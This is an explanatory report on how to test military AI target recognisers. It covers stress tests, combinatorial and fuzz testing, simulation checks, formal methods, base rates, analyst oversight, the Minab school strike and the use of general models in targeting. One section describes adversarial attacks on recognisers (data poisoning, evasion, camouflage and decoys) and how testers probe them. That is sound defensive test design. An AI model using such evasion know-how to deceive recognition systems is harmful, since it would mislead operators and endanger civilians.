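Earlier results also help testers decide how far apart to set the stress levels. Shaya's networks lost much of their accuracy at a 15° gap. A stress test that jumped from 0° to 15° would show that accuracy drops, but not whether it drops at 3° or 12°. A drone pilot who can't hold an exact angle needs to know how far off the angle can be before that happens.

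### A worked case: how much can the ground change?

Suppose masking controls show that the brigade's recogniser relies on the background. A network that sees only the vehicle does better on new scenes than one that sees the whole chip, as in Shaya's experiment. The testers now want to know how far the ground can change before the recogniser stops meeting its requirement.

Testers keep the vehicles, headings and depression angles the same as in training and change only the ground. Otherwise they might blame the ground for errors that have another cause, since Shaya's target-only network also lost most of its accuracy on new scenes. They start with stored chips and brighten the clutter in steps, which costs almost nothing.

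They also need a stopping rule, and they should agree on it before seeing any results. Say the contract requires the right name for at least 85% of vehicles, and the testers have 100 independent chips at each level. A recogniser whose true accuracy was exactly 85% would get 78 or fewer right about 4% of the time, and 92 or more about 3% of the time. That suggests the following rule:

- With 92 or more right, the level passes and the testers move to the next one.
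- With 79 to 91 right, the result is open. The testers move on, but the level stays outside the operating envelope until a larger test settles it.
- With 78 or fewer right, the recogniser has broken and the testers stop.

They also stop if the next level would exceed anything the mission could involve. The results below are invented.

| Clutter brightened by | Right out of 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|
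| 0 dB | 97 | Pass |
| 1 dB | 95 | Pass |
| 2 dB | 93 | Pass |
| 3 dB | 86 | Open |
| 4 dB | 74 | Stop |

The recogniser still works when the ground is about 26% brighter (2 dB) but fails when it is 58% brighter (4 dB). The commander can therefore tell that the recogniser isn't ready for the brigade's sector if the grass there varies in brightness by more than 2 dB between dry and wet days.

The clutter's brightness is easier to deal with than its texture, which large networks can also learn. The testers therefore repeat the exercise with clutter from other sites, and then with real vehicles on new ground. If the recogniser fails at the first new site as badly as Shaya's did, looking for a harder site is pointless, and the testers should instead work back towards the training ground until they find conditions in which it still works.

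The Department of Defense warns of chaotic responses, so a system that passes at 1 dB and 2 dB may still fail at 1.5 dB. It is therefore worth adding a few randomly chosen levels between the planned ones.

### Combining the factors

Several factors usually change at once. In winter a tank may stand on snow, partly behind a tree and under a net. Ten factors with three levels each give 59,049 combinations (3¹⁰). A team that set up and imaged ten a day would need about 16 years to cover them all.

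Combinatorial testing, one of three techniques that the Department of Defense's manual gives as examples of up-to-date methods, gets round this by covering every combination of a few factors rather than of all of them. The simplest version covers every pair. With three factors at two levels each, there are eight full combinations, but these four tests include every pair of levels:

| Test | Ground | Depression angle | Net |
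|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grass | 15° | No |
| 2 | Grass | 30° | Yes |
| 3 | Soil | 15° | Yes |
| 4 | Soil | 30° | No |

For instance, soil appears in the table once with a net and once without. But the method misses some failures. A recogniser that fails only on a netted vehicle on soil at 30° passes all four tests.

The saving grows quickly with more factors. Ten factors at three levels have 405 pairs of levels, and each test includes 45 of them, so any plan needs at least nine tests. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, show that 12 tests can cover all pairs for at most seven three-level factors, so ten factors need at least 13. They also list a 45-test plan for twelve three-level factors that covers every combination of levels for any three of them. If testers keep only the tests in which one chosen factor is at its rarest level, at most 15 tests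 remain, and these cover every pair of levels for the other eleven factors. The minimum for ten factors is therefore between 13 and 15 tests.

| Every combination of | Combinations of levels to cover | Tests that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Two factors | 405 | 15 |
| Three factors | 3,240 | 45 |
| Four factors | 17,010 | 183 |
| All ten factors | 59,049 | 59,049 |

According to NIST, the US standards institute, the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors but much faster with the number of levels. An eleventh factor therefore adds few tests. Increasing the levels of every factor from three to four raises the minimum number of tests needed to cover all pairs from nine to 16.

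A 15-test plan that covers every pair can include at most 1,800 of the 3,240 three-factor combinations, so it leaves at least 44% of them untested. NIST says that testing all pairs isn't enough because many failures appear only when more than two conditions hold, though it hasn't seen a failure that needed more than six. In a web server described in LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing*, single values caused about 40% of failures and pairs another 30%, so pairwise testing could have missed the remaining 30% or so.

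Those figures come from conventional software, where a fault is often one wrong condition in the code. A neural network has no such conditions, and its output depends on thousands of pixels at once, so the six-factor limit may not apply to it. NIST calls testing all combinations of four to six factors "effectively exhaustive", but using that phrase for a recogniser's test would require evidence from recognisers.

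Chance is a bigger practical problem. A web server given the same faulty input usually fails every time, so one try is enough to find the fault. A recogniser might get 80% of the netted tanks right in snow, so testing a single chip would probably miss the fault. Each of the 15 tests is therefore a set of conditions under which testers have to collect many chips. Showing an error rate below 5% under one set of conditions takes 59 independent chips without an error, or 885 for each vehicle type over the whole plan.

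When one of the 15 tests fails, the testers have to find the cause, because the failed test contains 45 pairs of factors. They can return the factors to normal one at a time, which takes ten more tests. If accuracy recovers when they remove either the snow or the net, but not when they change any other factor, the fault lies in the combination of snow and net. They then add that pair to the next test plan as a known failure.

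### Fuzz testing and differential testing

Combinatorial testing covers only the factors somebody thought to list. Fuzz testing, another technique named in the manual, feeds a system random and unexpected inputs. A fuzz test of a recogniser might include a chip with missing rows, an all-white chip, or one whose file gives a depression angle of 150° instead of 15°. The recogniser should reject these chips, so testers look for crashes and, more importantly, for cases where it reports a T-72 anyway.

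Testers learn more by changing real chips slightly, in ways that shouldn't alter the answer, than by using purely random pixels, which no radar produces. Seif and colleagues describe DeepTest, a tool that does this for ordinary images by searching for changes in brightness, contrast, position, scale and rotation that cause errors.

Not all of these changes suit radar. A vehicle's radar shadow always falls on the side away from the radar, so rotating a chip by 90° puts the shadow where it could never fall. An error on that chip would be weak evidence of how the recogniser performs in the field. Someone who understands the sensor has to approve the list of changes.

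Differential testing gives the same input to two similar programs and treats any disagreement as a sign of a fault, so it needs no labels. Suppose two recognisers examine 10,000 unlabelled chips from a new site and disagree on 40% of them. At least one recogniser is wrong on each disputed chip, so their error rates add up to at least 40%, and the worse of the two has an error rate of at least 20%. The testers can then have an analyst label only the disputed chips.

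Agreement between two recognisers proves much less than disagreement. If both were trained on the same chips, both may have learned to rely on the grass, and the test will not reveal the mistakes they share. The two programs should therefore differ in whether they can learn the suspected flaw. For a suspected background problem, a sensible pair would be one network trained on whole chips and another trained on the vehicle alone. Chips on which they disagree are good candidates for the next round of background tests.

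The method also suits the more routine task of checking a compressed model. Engineers often compress a model so that it will run on a drone's small processor, and the manual says evaluations will consider the effects. Running the original and compressed versions on the same image chips shows which answers changed.

To judge whether they have tried enough inputs, testers of ordinary software can measure the share of the code that their tests have run. DeepXplore, a differential-testing method that Seif and colleagues also mention, instead measures neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the tests have activated. Neuron coverage is easy to compute, but tests can activate every unit without including a condition such as snow. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes AI systems as lacking meaningful coverage criteria, and recommends scenarios that check for specific expected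 properties instead. For a recogniser, it seems better to measure how many of the mission's conditions the tests cover than how much of the network they activate.

### From stored images to live trials

Testers can run a stress plan in several settings, and it makes sense to start with the cheapest.

| Stage | What is real | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored images | The images and the model | Fast, repeatable tests | Covers only conditions somebody has imaged |
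| Simulation | The model | New angles, rare or dangerous conditions | May omit a detail that affects the model |
| Hardware in the loop | The software and its processor | Timing, memory limits, faults in the electronics | The scene is still simulated |
| Live trial | The sensor, vehicles, ground and weather | Effects nobody thought to simulate | Slow, expensive, few conditions |

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the recogniser runs on its real electronics while a computer feeds it simulated sensor signals. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI testing says that testing anything other than the actual software on its intended processor risks missing important failures. For example, a recogniser that takes two seconds per image chip on a drone may fall behind and drop images, even though it labels every chip correctly on a laptop. The government can run such tests only if it has bought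 the rights to the software, so the contract has to provide for those rights years in advance.

Findings from each stage should also guide testing in the others. Simulation can run thousands of cases and show which ones deserve a live trial. The guidebook mentions research that tries to find the ranges of scenario settings most worth testing by modelling how they affect performance. It also suggests using detailed, slow simulations to check simpler, faster ones.

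The whole process has to be checked against real images. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the department, concluded that digital engineering is no substitute for real-world testing of complex phenomena. In an earlier study, quoted in the guidebook, the board proposed exploring thousands of cases in simulation and then checking a range of extreme ones in the real world.

Testers check a simulation by comparing its predictions with live results under the same conditions. In the invented example below, each live score comes from 100 independent chips.

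| Ground | Accuracy predicted by simulation | Accuracy in live trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dry grass | 92% | 90% |
| Wet grass | 86% | 83% |
| Snow | 78% | 51% |

The live scores have a margin of error of six to ten points. The simulation's scores are consistent with the trials on grass but far off on snow, so officials could approve the simulation for grass and not for snow. The testers should also check which chips the recogniser gets wrong. If it fails on trucks in the simulation and on tanks in the trial, the similar averages on grass are a coincidence.

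This check works only where live data exist. According to the guidebook, no method can validate a simulation in regions without live data if the system may behave very irregularly there. This is awkward because testers want simulations mostly for conditions they can't try live. A recogniser may also respond to details that people and older algorithms ignore, so a simulated image can look right to an expert and still produce misleading test results.

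Live trials don't always provide good enough data. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reports that open-air ranges lack the instruments to record the many radio signals present during tests of systems that use the electromagnetic spectrum. Without that record, testers often can't tell why a system underperformed or validate a digital model of it.

### A radar study in three phases

*A Digital Engineering Approach to Testing Modern AI and Complex Systems* (Guerci, Gogineni and colleagues) applies a staged plan to an airborne radar that uses neural networks to detect and locate moving ground vehicles. The networks don't classify the vehicles. A blog post of the same title (2025) summarises the paper's set-up and results.

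In the baseline phase, the researchers measured how well three networks performed under expected conditions. They simulated the radar over the coast of southern California and produced 5,000 range-Doppler maps, which show distance on one axis and speed on the other.

In the excursion phase, they changed those conditions on purpose by raising the clutter by 6 dB, or four times the power, and performance fell significantly. To fix this, they enlarged the antenna from 50 elements to 200, so the stress finding led to a change in the radar instead of another round of training.

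The "black swan" phase was meant to uncover rare, damaging events that nobody had foreseen. The researchers used a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes synthetic images and another is trained to distinguish them from the originals. The generative network produced a clutter map in under 4 milliseconds, compared with 900 milliseconds for the conventional simulator. At those speeds, 5,000 maps take about 20 seconds instead of 75 minutes.

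According to the summary, the maps were realistic, but it doesn't describe any unforeseen failure that they exposed. This isn't very surprising, because this kind of generator learns to imitate the examples it was given and, without steering, will mostly produce similar maps. To find black swans, testers would need to steer it towards maps on which the detector fails, then ask a radar expert whether such maps could occur. The evidence for the excursion phase is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the black swan phase.

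### Testing against deliberate deception

Unlike snow, an enemy adapts to the recogniser. The Department of Defense's manual requires live-fire testing to include counter-AI techniques, such as data poisoning and evasion (deceiving a system into giving wrong results). Testers must consider attacks on the data, the model and the sensor.

For camouflage, testers mainly measure how far detection falls. They image the same vehicle from the same angle on the same day, with and without the camouflage, so that nothing else can explain the difference. For altered patterns on a vehicle, they measure how often the recogniser's output changes and how high its confidence score is for the wrong label. A missed tank may call for a different response from a tank reported as a truck.

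Decoys need a different measurement, because a recogniser can detect every real tank and still be useless if it also reports decoys as tanks. Suppose a sector holds ten tanks and 30 decoys, and the recogniser reports nine of the tanks and 18 of the decoys. It has detected 90% of the tanks, which may well meet the contract, but two-thirds of its reports are false, and each false report wastes an analyst's time or, worse, a missile.

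Many published attacks on image recognisers change the image file directly. These tests are cheap and can reveal a weakness, but they assume that the enemy controls the pixels. A physical measure has to work through the sensor, at whatever angle and distance the drone flies, and it also affects the radar echo in ways that an edited file may leave out. A digital test can therefore overstate or understate the danger, and only a trial with real objects can show which.

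Repairs for other faults also need to be retested under stress. Peng and colleagues warned that a network trained to ignore clutter may be easier to fool by interfering with the target, so a recogniser that has passed its background tests could have become less resistant to deception.

A pass shows only that the system handled the countermeasures the testers tried. If the developers know which nets and decoys will appear in the test, they can train on them, and the score will be a poor guide to how the system handles the enemy's next design. Testers should keep some countermeasures secret from the developers and add new ones each round.

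### What formal methods can prove

All the tests so far use a sample of inputs. Formal methods use mathematics to show that a property holds for every input in a defined set. For an image model, the usual property is that small changes to a particular chip can't change the model's answer.

Let x be a chip that the model correctly names as class c, and let ε be the largest change allowed in any pixel. The claim to prove is that, for every chip x′ with

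|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i,

the model's score for c is higher than its score for any other class.

One way to prove this is to track ranges instead of single values. Suppose a unit in the network calculates 2a − 3b from two pixels, where a is 0.50 and b is 0.20. With ε at 0.01, a lies between 0.49 and 0.51 and b between 0.19 and 0.21, so the unit's output must lie between 0.35 and 0.45. A program carries such ranges through every layer. If the lowest possible score for "T-72" is still above the highest possible score for every other name, this proves the answer for the whole set.

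The ranges tend to widen at each layer, so the program may fail to prove something that is true. More exact methods treat the network as a large set of equations and inequalities to solve, but they take far more computing. The guidebook cites Neurify, a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons in 2018. Tools have improved since then, but image models are large. A single layer that applies 16 filters to a 128×128 chip has 262,144 outputs.

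The proven region contains too many chips to test them all, but it covers only a tiny fraction of all possible chips. A 128×128 chip has 16,384 pixels. If each is stored as one of 256 brightness levels, an ε of 0.01 allows five values per pixel, so the region contains about 10^11,452 different chips. That is about one part in 10^28,005 of all possible chips.

The proof also leaves out most of the changes testers worry about. In the MSTAR chips that Li and colleagues used, average clutter values ranged from 0.084 to 0.215 across vehicles. Making the ground a quarter brighter changes those averages by about 0.02 to 0.05, well beyond an ε of 0.01. The proof therefore wouldn't cover the same tank on slightly brighter grass, let alone in snow or from another angle.

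Engineers can choose a more useful set, such as all the chips produced by brightening the clutter in one image by between 0 and 2 dB. A proof for that set would cover the levels between those tested in the earlier stress test, though only for that one image. Nobody can prove that a recogniser will never classify a bulldozer as a tank, because that would require a mathematical definition of every possible image of a bulldozer.

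According to the guidebook, most formal methods assume exact real numbers, but models often run with low-precision ones, and the rounding errors can build up. A proof about the mathematical network may therefore not hold exactly for the version on the drone.

Formal methods are better suited to the ordinary software around the network, because engineers can write down a specification for it. They can use these methods to show, for instance, that the program preparing the chips always delivers them in the format the next program expects.

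## What does a passed recognition test leave unproven about the whole system?

Suppose the brigade's recogniser passes every test described so far. It detects 95% of targets and raises a false alarm on 1% of other vehicles, at both new and familiar sites. The brigade then uses it to search a district with 10,000 vehicles. Ten are targets, and most of the rest are civilian cars, lorries and tractors.

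On average, the recogniser flags 9.5 of the ten targets. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990 vehicles, or about 100. Under 9% of the roughly 109 alerts are therefore correct.

### Why a good test score allows this

The model hasn't got any worse since the test. The share of alerts that are right (its precision) depends on how common the targets are as well as on the model. If π is the share of vehicles that are targets, d the detection probability and f the false alarm rate, then

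precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this formula to the same recogniser and 10,000 vehicles.

| Targets among the vehicles | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 950 | 90 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |

A test set with equal numbers of targets and other vehicles corresponds to the first row. A contractor could truthfully quote the 99% from that row, and a commander could wrongly expect the same figure in the district. Detection probability and false alarm rate carry over to a mission if its conditions match those of the test, but precision carries over only if targets are also as common in the mission as they were in the test.

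For 90% of the alerts in the district to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 9,500. To support a claim that the rate is that low, testers would need, by the rule of three, to run the system on some 28,000 independent non-target vehicles without a false alarm. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the system would miss more targets.

A second, independent check is more promising. If another source has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, about nine true alerts and one false one pass both checks, so 90% of the remaining alerts are correct. In July 2026, three members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The arithmetic supports this requirement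 only if the sources are independent, because two sources that draw on the same old database can make the same mistake.

### Recognising a vehicle and deciding to attack it

A correct alert can also be a bad reason to shoot. The ZIL-131, one of the ten MSTAR vehicles, is an army truck that civilians also drive. If the recogniser labels a farmer's truck as a ZIL-131, testers will score that as correct, but an operator can't tell from the label who owns the truck or whether it is carrying shells, flour or wounded people.

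Those facts matter because the law of war protects civilians, surrendering soldiers and the wounded, and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that an attacker must also do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. A truck may be a lawful target while soldiers unload ammunition from it and may no longer be one an hour later, even though its radar image is the same.

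In a 2021 interview, General Mike Murray, then head of the US Army's modernisation command, gave the example of a gunner who had to identify 90% of the vehicles on a set of flash cards. He couldn't imagine a well-trained algorithm failing to beat that score. The algorithm would identify the vehicle, and the gunner would decide whether the identification was right and pull the trigger.

Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence: Too Fragile to Fight?*, argue that a gunner tested with flash cards and a target-recognition algorithm perform different tasks and need different measures of success. A gunner who recognises a target can also work out why part of a scene might be worth attacking, judge roughly how sure to be, and interpret a situation that no card showed. The flash cards are a quick check on someone who already has these abilities, whereas the algorithm can do only what its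 score measures.

They go too far in calling it "simply false" that the performances of people and the algorithm are comparable. Testers can show both the same pictures and count the correct names, which gives a useful comparison. The claim that people cope far better with dirt on a lens or a noisy video feed dates from 2022, and models have improved since. But the main argument doesn't depend on how well the algorithm names vehicles. The recogniser has no output for "may lawfully be attacked", and developers couldn't simply add one, because the facts that decide the answer are mostly outside the image chip.

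### The analyst who reads the alerts

The brigade's analyst is supposed to supply those facts and catch the recogniser's mistakes. The analyst has an hour to review 109 alerts, or 33 seconds for each.

Suppose that, after a proper examination, the analyst correctly judges 90% of the vehicles that are targets and 90% of those that are not. The table shows what happens when the analyst examines every alert and when time pressure leads to one of two shortcuts.

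| What the analyst does | Targets passed on | False alerts passed on | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines every alert | 8.6 | 10 | 46% |
| Accepts half without examining them | 9.0 | 55 | 14% |
| Dismisses half without examining them | 4.3 | 5 | 46% |

Analysts over-trust the software when they accept its alerts without examining them, which researchers also call automation bias. They under-trust it when they dismiss its alerts, an understandable reaction when ten out of eleven are false. Even the careful analyst passes on more false alerts than targets, so having a human check every alert is weak reassurance when targets are rare.

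Operators may be more likely to over-trust a more accurate recogniser. Jatho and Kroll give a hypothetical example in which a system scores 98% accuracy and a trained person scores 88% on the same test, and ask whether the person would question the system under fire. The system's higher average doesn't show that it is right about the vehicle in front of the gunner, who may have noticed something the system missed. Operators who rarely identify vehicles unaided also lose practice, which makes them worse at catching errors.

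*Hands on the Trigger* (ARI, 2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that automation bias and short decision times systematically turn supervision into rubber-stamping. This is a claim about realistic combat conditions, not an experimental result, and "systematically" is hard to accept without measurements. How often analysts approve alerts without checking them probably depends on the time they have, their training and what the screen shows them.

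A team can also fail even when its members and machines each do their jobs correctly. In July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Jatho and Kroll, the ship's Aegis combat system had reassigned the airliner's old tracking number to a distant fighter jet. When someone asked what the aircraft with that number was doing, an operator correctly answered that it was a descending fighter. The answer described the wrong aircraft and contributed to the decision to fire. Testing the operator's ability to read the display would not have exposed this fault.

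### Testing the analyst and the recogniser together

Jatho and Kroll conclude that testers must measure people and machines as one system. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook similarly says it is critical to test human-machine teaming and "calibrated trust", which means that people rely on the software as much as it deserves in a given situation.

The final score alone does not measure this well enough. In the invented test below, two analysts each review the same 400 chips alongside the recogniser's answers.

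| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer right when the recogniser was right (360 chips) | 350 | 330 |
| Final answer right when the recogniser was wrong (40 chips) | 14 | 34 |
| Total right | 364 | 364 |

Two teams, each made up of an analyst and the recogniser, both score 91%. Analyst A catches only 35% of the recogniser's errors, while analyst B catches 85% but also overrules it 30 times when it is right. If the recogniser's accuracy drops to 60% in a town, and the analysts catch errors and overrule correct answers at the same rates as before, A's team falls to 72% and B's only to 89%. A test manager who saw only the total scores would have no reason to prefer B for the town or to train the two analysts differently.

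Testers need enough errors to tell the cases apart. A recogniser with 98% accuracy makes only eight mistakes in 400 chips, and testers would need about 5,000 chips to see 100. They can plant extra mistakes instead, but analysts who meet many mistakes in a test will probably be more suspicious than they would be in the field. Testers can reduce this problem by spreading a few planted errors over many ordinary shifts. They should also record how long the analyst spent on each alert and whether they opened a second source, since a right answer after two seconds may be luck.

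The team test should include the same time pressure, interruptions and rarity of targets as the mission, and a comparison group that works without the recogniser. Without that group, testers can't tell whether the software improved the analysts' decisions or merely made them faster. Real users should take part, because a test of the AI alone would not have revealed the soldiers' unclear orders in Andersson and colleagues' Finnish experiment.

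A detection score doesn't show that a recogniser protects civilians, because that claim needs evidence about civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm increased when the AI was introduced, but the US also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, so the timing can't establish that the AI was responsible.

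### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026) reports that at least 157 people died, most of them children. Iranian officials have given higher figures.

The school building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. According to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), walls had separated it from the base since 2015, and a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

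Three kinds of fault could lead to such a strike, and they call for different remedies.

| Fault | What it would mean here | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition error | Software or an analyst looks at a current image and mistakes a school for a military building | No official finding of one |
| Stale data | A database still lists the building as military | A preliminary US inquiry points to this |
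| Procedural error | Somebody has a warning, but it doesn't stop the strike | Unnamed officials and sources describe this |

The evidence for stale data is the strongest. *US at fault in strike on school in Iran, preliminary inquiry says* (Irish Times, 2026) cites people briefed on the inquiry, who said that officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, set the strike's coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Officials stressed that the findings were preliminary and that they didn't yet know why nobody had double-checked the data.

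Two accounts describe procedural errors. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (Associated Press, 2026) cites a US official who said that one analyst had apparently identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the people developing targets didn't know. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, cites sources who said that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about badly outdated intelligence in a rush to supply targets. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon has not confirmed them.

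AI's role in the Iran school strike remains unsettled. The Washington Post reported that Maven, US forces' targeting software, suggested and ranked targets for the operation and supplied coordinates. The Post didn't establish whether Maven had suggested the school, and a former senior defence official cautioned against assuming that Maven was involved, since the US had been building target lists for Iran for decades. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) summarises a Semafor report in which former military officials and others familiar with the operation blamed human failures. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting and a person had made the final decision, but EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that the Pentagon had still not published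 its findings.

AI could have contributed without misrecognising anything, for instance by using the old database entry or by passing targets along faster than people could check them. No published official finding confirms this or rules it out.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the US never targets civilians. A US official told Cohen that the inquiry was taking so long because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. President Trump first said he didn't think the US had carried out the attack, but later accepted that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have led to it.

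Critics reply that the mistakes were avoidable. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of cuts to the staff who worked to limit civilian harm. Wes Bryant, who had worked in the department's civilian-protection office, said the cuts stopped the office from updating the lists of sites that forces must not strike. In July, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) published a letter asking why the military had not taken the school off its list of targets, although US intelligence had warned years earlier that it should. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

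If the preliminary findings hold, a higher recognition score would not have prevented the strike. A recogniser that only had to confirm that there was a building at the given coordinates would have done so correctly. Somebody had to ask what the building was now used for, and seeing recent satellite images might have led them to ask. A recognition tool could help by flagging sites that had changed since their database entries, but testers would have to design a test for that task.

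The volume of targets made such questions harder to ask. By 11 March, Central Command had hit 5,500 targets, or about 460 a day. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The Minab case partly supports them, because people made the final decisions, by the military's own account, but their approval could be no more reliable than the information they were given.

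### What DoD Directive 3000.09 adds

Department of Defense weapons policy already covers more than the component. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department must test the complete weapon in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request the operator's input. Operators need training, displays they can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching the weapon on and off. If engineers change the weapon after operational testing, they must test it again to confirm that its safety features still work.

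The requirements for the same recogniser can therefore differ greatly depending on where a force installs it. On an unarmed drone that sends alerts to an analyst, it falls outside the directive. Inside a missile that picks out and attacks tanks with no further human action, it becomes part of an autonomous weapon. Senior officials must then normally approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding, and a 99% score on MSTAR would give them almost none of the information they need. The directive exempts some defensive systems and allows waivers for urgent military need.

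The directive was still in force in June 2026, when ARI (2026) objected in a letter to the congressional armed services committees that the directive leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined and that the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Leaving the phrase undefined lets commanders supervise a missile-defence gun differently from a drone that hunts vehicles, but it gives testers no pass mark. Testers have to choose measures for each weapon, such as how many seconds an operator has to stop an attack and how often operators succeed in trials.

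The directive's scope is a bigger gap for a case like Minab, because the directive covers weapon systems and software that proposes targets to planners isn't one. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would order the department to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That would bring tools like Maven under the policy. To address the fault the preliminary inquiry found, the revised directive would also have to make somebody responsible for checking how old the target data are.

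## Is narrow-first testing still practised now that general models are in military use?

Narrow-first testing is still practised, but only in part. The US Army introduces target recognisers one task at a time, and it started a recent one on a single target. General language models have entered military use by a separate, faster route, under a policy that sets a deadline for adopting them but leaves the method to later guidance.

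### A tank recogniser at Fort Carson

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control programme (NGC2) aims to replace separate command-post tools with applications that share one pool of data. The 4th Infantry Division has tested a prototype in Colorado in a series of exercises called Ivy Sting. In the first, in September 2025, an observer on a hill sent a digital request to one gun, which fired one round. The second, that November, used three guns, a drone and a recogniser that searched the drone's video for tanks.

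The U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), a transcript of a call with reporters, gives the fullest public account. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, said his team had spent a week training the models on "hulks", the old vehicles that troops shoot at on the range. Recognition of a tank by the software started a fire mission, but a person still looked at the target before anyone fired. ASDNews' *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025), which reads like a supplier's publicity, describes the targets as T-72s and names the software as Striveworks' Chariot.

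Ellis said the trial had proved the concept "against one target", and the team knew roughly where that target was. He thought the recogniser made the division faster but couldn't say by how much, and he gave no accuracy figure. Breaking Defense's *‘That’s a tank’* (2025) adds that telling several targets apart was still to come.

This was a demonstration more than a test. The models trained on hulks in one impact area and then found a hulk in the same area, so a model that had learned the ground around the hulks could have done just as well. A detection probability also can't be estimated from one target, and Ellis didn't mention a false alarm rate. It was still a sensible first step, and the plan to add targets gradually is a clear example of narrow-first development.

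The Army has other single-task recognisers in development. Breaking Defense reported that one from BAE was due to join an Army exercise, and the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (2025) describes work on another for small drones.

The network around the Fort Carson recogniser has grown quickly, but that growth is not evidence that the recogniser can tell a tank from a truck. The U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* describes a full-division exercise held before a larger one in California in summer 2026. *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year's end* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Army then planned to link two divisions by the end of the year. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reports that in October the Army awarded nine companies $93.6 million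 for NGC2 applications.

### A language model in Maven

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence and helps commanders plan and direct operations. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds. Developers are trying to go faster still. In June, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) described a tool built from software agents, which are programs that carry out several steps on their own.

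Kane and Chaudhry trace the policy behind this to the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026. The strategy requires the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements that are not set by law. On 1 May the department raised the number of companies cleared to supply such models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

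A presidential memorandum of 5 June made assurance, the work of ensuring that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the memorandum didn't assign this work to an office or direct any funding to it. They add that the department missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

Much less is public about how anyone tested Claude for this job. Kane and Chaudhry give the number of targets but no error rate, and that count measures only how fast the system worked. The department may hold classified results, but outsiders can't tell whether testers checked the target proposals against a known answer, measured the analysts and the model together, or did neither.

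### How well do general models recognise military targets?

Public benchmarks give a rough idea of how well general models interpret military images. *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 vision-language models, which take both images and text, on 10,738 overhead photographs of military sites in 24 countries. The models had no extra training for the task. Most questions were multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25% on those.

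| Task | Best score | Best model | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the broad type of site | 81.7% | Gemini-3-Flash | 61.0% |
| Name the exact type of site | 87.9% | Gemini-3-Flash | 41.2% |
| Say whether an object is present | 86.8% | LLaVA-v1.6 | 85.7% |
| Count objects | 63.5% | Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 59.3% |
| Infer what a site is used for | 66.7% | Gemini-3-Flash | 39.7% |
| Draw a box around a described object | 49.9% | GPT-5.4 | 49.9% |

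The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may well do better. Their unevenness across tasks is more interesting than their overall scores. Gemini-3-Flash had the best overall average, 71.4%, but scored zero at drawing boxes, which a commander could not have known from the average alone.

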